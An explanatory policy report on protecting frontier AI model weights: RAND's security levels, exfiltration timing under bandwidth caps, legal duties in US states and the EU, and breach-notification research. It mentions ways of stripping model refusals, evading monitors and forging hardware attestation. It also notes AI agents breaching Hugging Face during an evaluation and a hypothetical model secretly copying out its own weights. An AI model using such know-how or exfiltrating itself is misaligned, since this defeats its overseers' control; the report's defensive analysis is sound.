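# Would legally mandated security controls protect AI model weights?

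## What are model weights, and what does protecting them take?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight so that the model predicts the text better. Nearly everything the finished model can do comes from its weights. The developer stores them in a set of files, which for the largest models total a terabyte or more, about the capacity of a good laptop's disk.

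California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that touch on how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, guard model weights. These laws are too new to judge by their results. But hospitals and banks have had similar legal duties for decades, and researchers have studied how those duties affected the number of breaches. How much of that experience applies to model weights depends on what stealing and guarding them involves.

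### What a thief gets

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of creating it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The thief still needs computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. Keeping the architecture secret offers only weak protection, because an engineer can memorise it and a capable thief might work it out from the weights file.

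A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and it cannot delete copies from machines it does not control. If a copy reaches the open internet, guarding the others no longer keeps the weights secret.

Most of the developer's safeguards stay behind as well, because they run on its servers and are not in the weights file. When a customer uses a model over the internet, those servers screen and log the requests, and can shut the account of anyone who asks for help with a weapon. Training also teaches the model itself to refuse some requests. These refusals are copied with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with a little more training.

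### Who might steal weights, and RAND's five levels

Criminals could steal model weights to sell them or demand a ransom. An employee might take them out of a grudge, or from a belief that the model should belong to everybody. A competitor could use them to avoid doing its own training run. States have the most patience and the most money. RAND cites a 2020 US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, and a remark by the then director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

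RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software and phishing to bribery, planting a trained candidate in a job, and military takeover. It then asked experts which attackers could manage each one. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for state-level attackers. RAND used this work to create five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of controls |
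|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who fire untargeted attacks at everybody | Login with a second factor; encrypted weights; a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys; a penetration test by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, the firm's own disgruntled employees | A few central stores for the weights; two-person approval; background checks; two independent layers of defence |
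| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encrypted computing; a ban on phones near the machines; a security team of about 100; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection; armed guards; nobody alone with the system; eight independent layers |

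Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good practice done thoroughly, and the experts largely agreed on them. At SL3 the defender has to assume that the attacker may already be inside with a valid password, so this level covers both insiders and criminal gangs. Defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. At SL4 the defender stops trusting software for anything critical and builds the limits into hardware.

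RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. A later essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined top-tier state. The essay and the RAND study share authors, so they are not independent opinions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sketches what such a facility would need. The weights would sit in enclaves that run only the bare minimum of software, on a network with no outside connection. Links between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

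RAND's security scale is based on expert judgement, including interviews with 32 people, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. Nobody has tested it by measuring how often attacks succeed at each level. The experts disagreed sharply about the most capable attackers. Some thought that the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warns that its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, which matters if legislators consider writing "SL3" into a statute.

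### The main controls

RAND's experts agreed more readily on which controls belong at each level than on which matter most. The simplest control to explain is limiting how many people and machines can access the weights. In a loosely run company, a researcher can copy the weights to another server to try something out, and the copy stays there. At SL2, the security team looks for such copies. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the file directly; they work through a narrow software interface, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code against the weights under an output limit, 50 handle them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some held that weights cannot be secure until the number of people with access falls to the low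 tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The SL3 rule would also hinder some work, since popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need the full weights.

Two-person approval stops any one employee from changing the code that protects the weights. Copying the whole file takes several people's consent, including a senior executive's. A thief who takes over one employee's laptop therefore can't do either. A thief with two laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other in the middle of the night, so at SL4 RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours in which other staff can see the change and block it.

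Encryption is easy while the file sits on a disk. To run the model the chips need the actual numbers, and an intruder who controls the machine can ordinarily read them from memory at that moment. Confidential computing closes this gap by keeping the numbers in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's operator cannot look into. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how one version, from the company OPAQUE, hands out the decryption key:

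- The machine asks a separate key server for a single-use challenge.
- Its chips answer with a signed measurement of the software they are running, tied to that challenge so that nobody can replay an old answer.
- The key server checks the signatures and releases the key, sealed to that one workload. If anything fails to match, the weights stay locked.

The weak point of confidential computing is the signature, because an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge a proof that looks exactly like a genuine one. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. In 2024, RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was the strategic next step, but judged it not yet ready for production use on AI chips. It was still listed as a need in 2026, when more than 20 experts ranked what AI security most needs for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker,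 Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

These controls help less when the thief has permission to access the weights, so the firm also has to vet its staff. At SL3 it checks every employee's background and screens those with access to weights every six months. At SL4 it adds the kind of monitoring that the US military applies to people who handle nuclear weapons. Screening for disloyalty misses a good deal, because a foreign agent can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who finds the company too secretive, and the employee may never learn whom the file was for. Colleagues are a partial defence. RAND cites a US Defense Department report in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases that ended in conviction.

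Red-teaming, or hostile testing, means hiring people to attack your own system. At SL2, an accredited outside firm tries to break in before anyone calls the system secure. At SL3, the testers are an elite team with a large budget, and the developer gives them the system's design, its source code and an employee's login so that they can also act as insiders. At SL4, a program inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself out to the internet. IFP would also have the government's own hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, arguing that commercial testers cannot reproduce a state's methods. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a specification for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews. The ranking may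 still be right, but these ties are a reason to give it less weight.

### How long does a terabyte take to copy?

A cap on outgoing data works only because weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each takes up 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte. That size is realistic, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. If the data centre limited all outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need at least 10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours, to copy the file out. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 12 days.

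A cap like that leaves enough bandwidth for ordinary use, at least for text. English takes about six bytes a word, so 1 megabyte a second is about 170,000 words a second. RAND's experts nevertheless disagreed sharply about caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that does little harm to legitimate work, and others called them ineffective and ruinous to it.

The cap slows the copying but does not stop it. The extra time helps only if somebody is watching the traffic and has the authority to cut it off. At 10 megabytes a second, a theft that starts on Friday evening finishes late on Saturday night. A theft that takes 12 days leaves more time to notice, but RAND observes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, so 12 days is far too short to catch an intruder of that sort.

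RAND's own caps are therefore far tighter. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, a rate at which the terabyte would take about 285 years. At SL4 all network connections together may send out perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size in a year, so the full file would take 20 years. At SL5 the network has no outside link, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any route, including on disks, so the terabyte would take 20 months.

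A thief can shorten the transfer by shrinking the file. Developers know how to store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, with decent performance, which would cut the transfer from 28 hours to 14. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a fraction of these might be dangerous enough. RAND advises planners to assume that the useful size is a tenth of the full size or less. On that assumption, the theft would take under three hours with the 10-megabyte cap and two years with the SL4 cap.

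A thief who controls the servers could also disguise pieces of the weights as normal traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's answers to catch this, with the aim of making covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### The record so far

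The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of stolen frontier weights as of December 2025. In two similar cases, a model leaked without a break-in, through someone the company had allowed to have a copy. Meta's language model LLaMA reached the open internet in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024. RAND counts the two as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of a leading model.

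A case from October 2026 came closer to a burglary. Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies, told customers that intruders had used internal credentials to get into their accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Secrets are the digital keys that let people and programs into other systems. Unfinished models in customers' accounts are very different from a frontier developer's own weights, and the company's wording doesn't make clear whether the thieves took any working model. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, adds that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group with financial motives, and that the stolen data included billing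 records and secrets.

In most breaches of AI companies, the thief gets company data but not the weights. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and reached internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company's statement as reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents were OpenAI's, running in a cybersecurity evaluation. Criminals often steal access to a model rather than the model itself. Greig describes Google's findings on gangs that hijack a company's account with an AI provider and resell access to it, running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. For a gang that wants quick money, this is much easier than moving a terabyte of weights and then finding the machines to run the model.

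A competitor can also copy much of what a model can do without touching its weights. In distillation, the competitor signs up as a customer, asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model imitates the original but has different weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three US agencies said six AI firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Caps on outgoing data don't prevent distillation, because the answers are the product itself. The defences are limits on each account's use and software that detects suspicious patterns of questions.

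Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a developer can gather weights onto a few guarded servers, whereas the know-how for building a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Even if a law protected weights perfectly, a rival could still hire the people who know how to make new ones.

The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence that criminals have not stolen model weights, since they tend to advertise what they have for sale. It is weaker evidence about states. National security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to run it secretly, and the victim might not know about the theft or might choose not to disclose it.

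### Four kinds of legal duty

A security mandate can take four forms. A law can require a firm to have certain controls, such as a cap on outgoing data or a rule that two people must approve every copy. It can require the firm only to describe its controls, publicly or to a regulator, and let the firm choose them. It can require the firm to have its controls checked, and it matters a great deal who checks them. Under self-certification, which some schemes call attestation, an officer of the firm signs a statement that it meets the rules, while in an outside audit a third party examines the controls. Finally, a law can require the firm to report failures, as breach notification laws do when they make a company that has lost data tell the people affected, a regulator or both. Statutes usually combine these forms.

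Only a duty to have controls directly obstructs a thief, and it is the hardest to legislate because the legislator must choose the controls. According to RAND, a firm can faithfully follow a list of controls that is too loose and remain insecure, while a list that is too rigid leads the firm to neglect its own particular weaknesses. A duty to describe security avoids this choice, but it works only if somebody holds the firm to its description. An outside check can do that if the checker is able to find what is wrong. A duty to report takes effect after the theft. A bank customer who hears of a breach can cancel the card, but nobody can cancel stolen weights, so a report is useful mainly to other developers and to governments. The duty can also help the firm before any theft, if the prospect of having to report one frightens it into spending more on security.

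## What do AI laws require of companies that hold frontier model weights?

Of the AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to protect their weights to a particular standard, which is "adequate" protection. The three state laws require the largest developers to publish a description of their security and to follow it. They require a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, with a few narrow exceptions. Bills in the US Congress would go further, but Congress had passed none of them by the end of September 2026.

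### Which companies the state laws cover

California passed its law first, and the other two states copied most of the wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives January 1, 2026 as the start date.

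New York's governor signed a first version of the state's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a heavily amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the whole first version with a new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both versions have the same name, so older summaries may describe the repealed one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version lacks the outside audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines in earlier drafts.

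Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main security duties start a year later.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as whoever trains one. Most of the duties that concern weights apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup that trained a frontier model with investors' money but had only $300 million in revenue doesn't have to publish anything about how it guards the weights.

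These laws apply to companies that train models, not to those that only hold a copy of someone else's. Intruders entered customer accounts at the hosting company Fireworks AI in October 2026, but the laws don't require such a company to protect weights its customers upload unless it has also trained a frontier model. The laws therefore don't cover some of the places weights can leak from, including outside recipients like the one behind the Mistral leak.

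The New York and California laws differ slightly in reach. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no such limit and may reach developers based elsewhere.

### What a developer has to write

In each state, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which is the company's own set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or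 carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The framework must cover ten topics, and the seventh is the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against tampering or copying by insiders or outsiders. Nothing else in the three statutes deals with how to guard weights. The clause doesn't mention a second login factor, a cap on outgoing data, two-person approval or RAND's levels. Another topic is how the developer uses national standards, international standards and industry best practice, so a developer could adopt one of RAND's levels in its framework.

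New York's wording is slightly more demanding. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. New York also lets the office that runs the law make regulations.

None of the three legislatures defined "unreleased". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models through their own servers and keep the weights to themselves. If "unreleased" means that the developer hasn't distributed the weights, the clause covers nearly all weights worth stealing, but if it means that the developer hasn't yet launched the model, the clause stops applying on launch day. The grammar favours the wider reading, because "unreleased" describes the weights and not the model. That reading also makes more sense, since the weights of a launched model are still worth stealing. Until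 a court or regulator settles the point, though, a developer could argue that its framework need not cover launched models.

Because the developer has to comply with its own framework, a specific promise becomes a legal duty. If a framework states that two people must approve every copy of the weights, a company that lets an engineer make copies alone has broken the law, and the state's attorney general can sue. If the framework states only that the company restricts copying as appropriate, the same conduct may be legal. The statutes don't require developers to make the more specific promise.

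A developer can also change the commitments in its framework without anyone's permission, even if the change weakens security. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The published version may not reveal much. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It then has to keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it. Some redaction is unavoidable, because thieves could also read the published version. A developer is also prohibited from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

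New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A developer must file a statement of its names, offices, main owners and contact people, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the law. It can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a statement, and the penalty is $1,000 a day. The statement doesn't have to include anything about security.

### Who checks

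California law does not require anyone outside a developer to check whether it follows its framework. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general can sue, but neither has a duty to inspect. The developer must describe how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them, and must state in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. It could meet both requirements honestly without hiring anyone to test the security of its weights.

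The state might instead learn of a problem from employees. California protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken this law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on what it has done in response. A security engineer who discovers that nobody enforces the promised two-person rule would probably be protected, but a researcher on another team who notices the same thing might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

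A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services administers the state's law. The office reviews incident reports and receives summaries of some risk assessments, by default every three months. It can write rules, and large developers pay its costs. The act does not require audits or include its own whistleblower protections.

Illinois has California's whistleblower protections and an annual outside audit, which starts on January 1, 2028, the same day as the duty to have a framework. The Illinois General Assembly set out the audit's rules in some detail:

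- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make it read them on the premises and forbid it to take notes or copies, which is sensible, because an auditor's laptop is one more thing to steal from.
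- The auditor's report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work.
- Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

In this compliance audit, the auditor must check whether the framework covers weight security and whether the developer follows it. A demanding auditor could investigate further when assessing internal controls, but the act doesn't require anyone to judge whether the measures would stop a given kind of thief, or to try breaking in. The auditor must have experience working with experts in "the safety of frontier models", but the act doesn't mention expertise in computer security.

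### When a theft has to be reported

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the first kind on its list is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois have the same clause, including the requirement of death or injury.

If a developer discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied the complete weights of its best model, but nobody has been hurt, this clause does not require it to report the theft to any of the three states. The theft becomes reportable if the service later uses the model in an operation that kills people and the developer learns enough to connect the deaths with the stolen copy. The developer then has 15 days to report it in California. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it has grounds for a reasonable belief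 that a reportable incident has occurred.

All three states give a developer only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft of model weights has to meet the definition of a critical safety incident before this deadline can apply.

Other parts of the definition would cover some thefts that injure nobody. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also a critical safety incident, so a developer might have to report an attack with stolen weights that caused more than $1 billion of damage. Another kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A model that secretly copied out its own weights might count as this kind of incident, but an ordinary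 theft by people would not.

The whistleblower part of California's law defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of weights that results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't add to what a company must report. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements and might be able to use that power to ask for reports of thefts without casualties, but the examples in the statute mostly concern what happens after an incident that already qualifies.

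The public won't see developers' reports, because all three states exempt them from open-records laws. The agencies may share the reports with other parts of government. The public will get annual summaries without company names, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

California sets penalties by severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These caps apply to a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the framework, and in Illinois also to a missing audit. Only the attorney general can sue. The smallest company that counts as large has $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty would be 0.2 percent of that. Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents,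 but the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so the startup with $300 million in sales would have security duties in Europe that it doesn't have in California.

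Article 55(1)(d) requires these providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on. Unlike the state laws, it requires them to be secure regardless of what they have written down. The Act's preamble mentions model theft and accidental leaks among the risks to consider, and securing weights among the ways to address them. The article does not explain how much protection is adequate.

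The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, partly explains what the EU AI Act means by "adequate" cybersecurity. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. At a minimum, the goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3. It must also cover any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. Whether that includes a hostile intelligence service depends on interpretation, and the company interprets the requirement first.

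An appendix to the Code lists safeguards, many of which match the controls that RAND's experts proposed. A signatory commits to recording every device that holds the weights, encrypting them in storage and in transit, limiting who and what can reach them, and checking the backgrounds of people with access. It may substitute other measures that achieve the same ends. It also commits to testing its defences through red-teaming, and through reviews by independent outsiders where its own expertise falls short. A model is exempt if anyone can already download one at least as capable, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

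The Code goes further than the Act on reporting. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and it defines them by their consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of model weights that hasn't led to any of these doesn't obviously qualify. The Code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to send a first report, even if nobody has been harmed. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to report such a theft.

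These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to fix a problem and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, about a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois.

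### US federal law

The federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments of their models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release. Developers can stay out of the framework without breaking the law. On September 29, 2026, top AI executives signed an accord with the president on frontier model safety, which *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) counts among the voluntary measures by the industry and the White House.

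The federal government has binding rules on exporting weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Export controls determine who may receive a model's weights but don't set out how the company that holds them should guard them against theft.

The US House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, is the bill that offers the most on weight security. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

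The bill uses most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but omits the condition about death or injury. Accessing, copying or altering a frontier model's weights without authorization would therefore be an incident even if no one were hurt. The developer in the example above would have to report the theft based on what it found that Monday. The bill also requires a published framework, and its clause on weights refers to "nonpublic" weights where the state laws use "unreleased". That wording removes most of the doubt about whether the clause covers models already on sale, because a company can sell access to a model for years without making its weights public.

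The bill also measures size differently, defining a large frontier developer as one that over the previous 36 months took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The startup that sold only $300 million of services would be covered if it had spent $1 billion, as a company training frontier models might well have done.

The bill would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for each topic in a framework, including the security of weights, within 180 days of enactment. The bill leaves the strictness of these requirements to the under secretary, so they could be as loose as a list of headings or as strict as one of RAND's levels.

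The bill would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complies with its own framework, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also need a federally licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a security flaw would count only to the extent that it affects that balance.

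The licence gives the assessor a reason to be strict, because the under secretary could revoke it if a model the assessor had verified turned out not to meet the test. The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the model failed because the developer did not carry out the fix. The Illinois act has nothing comparable for its auditors.

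The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Mills also lists the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, as a bill with mandatory requirements. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills later that month.

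A federal law could displace the state ones. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say their bill would avoid a patchwork of state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. All three states let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal regime that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. Illinois lets a developer comply with its whole act this way, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

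The table sets each law, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced, against the four kinds of duty.

| Law | Have controls | Describe them | Have them checked | Report a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only those in the developer's own framework | Yes, in public, with redactions | No | Only after death or injury, with narrow exceptions; 15 days |
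| New York State Senate's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only those in the developer's own framework | Yes, "in detail", with redactions | No | Only after death or injury, with narrow exceptions; 72 hours |
| Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, from January 2027 | Only those in the developer's own framework, from January 2028 | Yes, from January 2028, with redactions | Annual outside audit of compliance, from January 2028 | Only after death or injury, with narrow exceptions; 72 hours |
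| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | "Adequate" protection; the voluntary Code lists safeguards | Under the Code, a stated security goal | The Commission can evaluate; under the Code, tests and some outside reviews | Under the Code, yes, within five days; under the Act alone, doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives | The developer's own framework, with federal minimum requirements | Yes, in public | Annual outside audit; for the largest developers, also a licensed assessor | Yes, with no need for death or injury |

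## Did breach notification laws reduce breaches?

Breach notification laws, which make firms disclose losses of personal data, probably cut identity theft in the United States by a few percent, at least in their early years. Researchers disagree about whether the laws also reduced the number of breaches. Two teams compared American states before and after the laws, and one found fewer breaches while the other found no change.

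Researchers can compare states with and without breach notification laws because states adopted them at different times. California's law took effect in 2003, most other states followed between 2005 and 2009, and Alabama and South Dakota came last, in 2018.

### How a letter could prevent a theft

As Kesari explains in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), the laws could help in two ways. First, they could let victims protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card, or by freezing their credit file so that nobody can use a stolen Social Security number to open a loan in their name. The firm has still lost the data, but the thief earns less from it. Second, the laws could make firms spend more on security beforehand, because a firm that has to disclose a breach risks lawsuits, bad press and the loss of customers.

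The argument that notification laws increase security spending depends on who pays for a breach. Suppose a $100,000 safeguard would prevent a breach that would cost the firm $50,000 and its customers $250,000. The firm has no financial reason to buy it. If a duty to notify would add $60,000 to the firm's own losses, buying the safeguard would save the firm $10,000.

Identity theft figures reflect both effects, but breach figures reflect only the spending, and only the spending could carry over to model weights.

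### Why breach counts mislead

Nobody knows how many breaches happen. Researchers count the ones that become public, and a notification law changes how many become public.

A breach notification law can reduce breaches and still look like a failure, because it can also raise the share of breaches that firms report. Suppose the firms in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and report 40 of them. The state passes a notification law, which leads firms to improve their security, and breaches fall to 75 a year. The law also leads firms to report 80 percent of their breaches instead of 40 percent. Breaches have fallen by a quarter, but reported breaches have risen by half, from 40 to 60.

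The recorded number of breaches is the true number multiplied by the share reported. In the example, the true number falls by 25% and the share reported doubles, so the recorded number rises by 50% (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). A researcher who sees only the 50% rise cannot calculate the 25% fall without knowing how much reporting changed.

Guo and Fluharty (2024), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Negative Events and Auditor Behavior*, found that breach notification laws increased the number of cyber incidents that companies disclosed. Reporting also varies widely between countries with the same law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required notification in every member state since May 2018. The Berlin research institute HIIG counted the notifications up to November 2019 and found fewer than 200 per 100,000 firms in Italy, Spain and Romania, and more than 7,000 in Denmark, Ireland and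 the Netherlands. Danish firms are very unlikely to have suffered 35 times as many breaches as Italian ones. HIIG suggests that a high figure can also reflect better detection and a business culture that favors over-reporting.

The error can also run in the other direction, because a firm can report only the breaches it has noticed, and a duty to report gives it a reason not to look too hard. The economists Laube and Böhme modelled this in 2016 and concluded that mandatory reporting would probably not reduce breaches by much, even on optimistic assumptions, because the audits and penalties that would make firms report honestly are hard to design.

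### How researchers compare states

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that got a law with the change in places that had not yet got one. Suppose a state's identity theft reports rise by 30 per 100,000 people after it passes a law, from 100 to 130, while reports in a similar state without a law rise by 40, from 80 to 120, over the same years. The estimated effect of the law is 30 − 40 = −10, a reduction of 10 reports per 100,000 people, even though reports rose in both states.

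The comparison assumes that without the law both states would have seen the same rise, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the states moved in parallel in the years before the law. With fifty states and fifteen years of data, a single regression makes all the comparisons together. It removes the effects of permanent differences between states, such as California's size, and of anything that affects every state in the same year, such as a new kind of attack.

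Synthetic control is a variation for cases where no single state is a good comparison. The researcher combines several states, perhaps half Oregon, a third Georgia and the rest Nevada, choosing the mix so that its identity theft figures matched the adopting state's for years before the law. The gap between the two after the law is the estimate of its effect. When states adopt a law at different times, the researcher repeats this for each state and averages the gaps.

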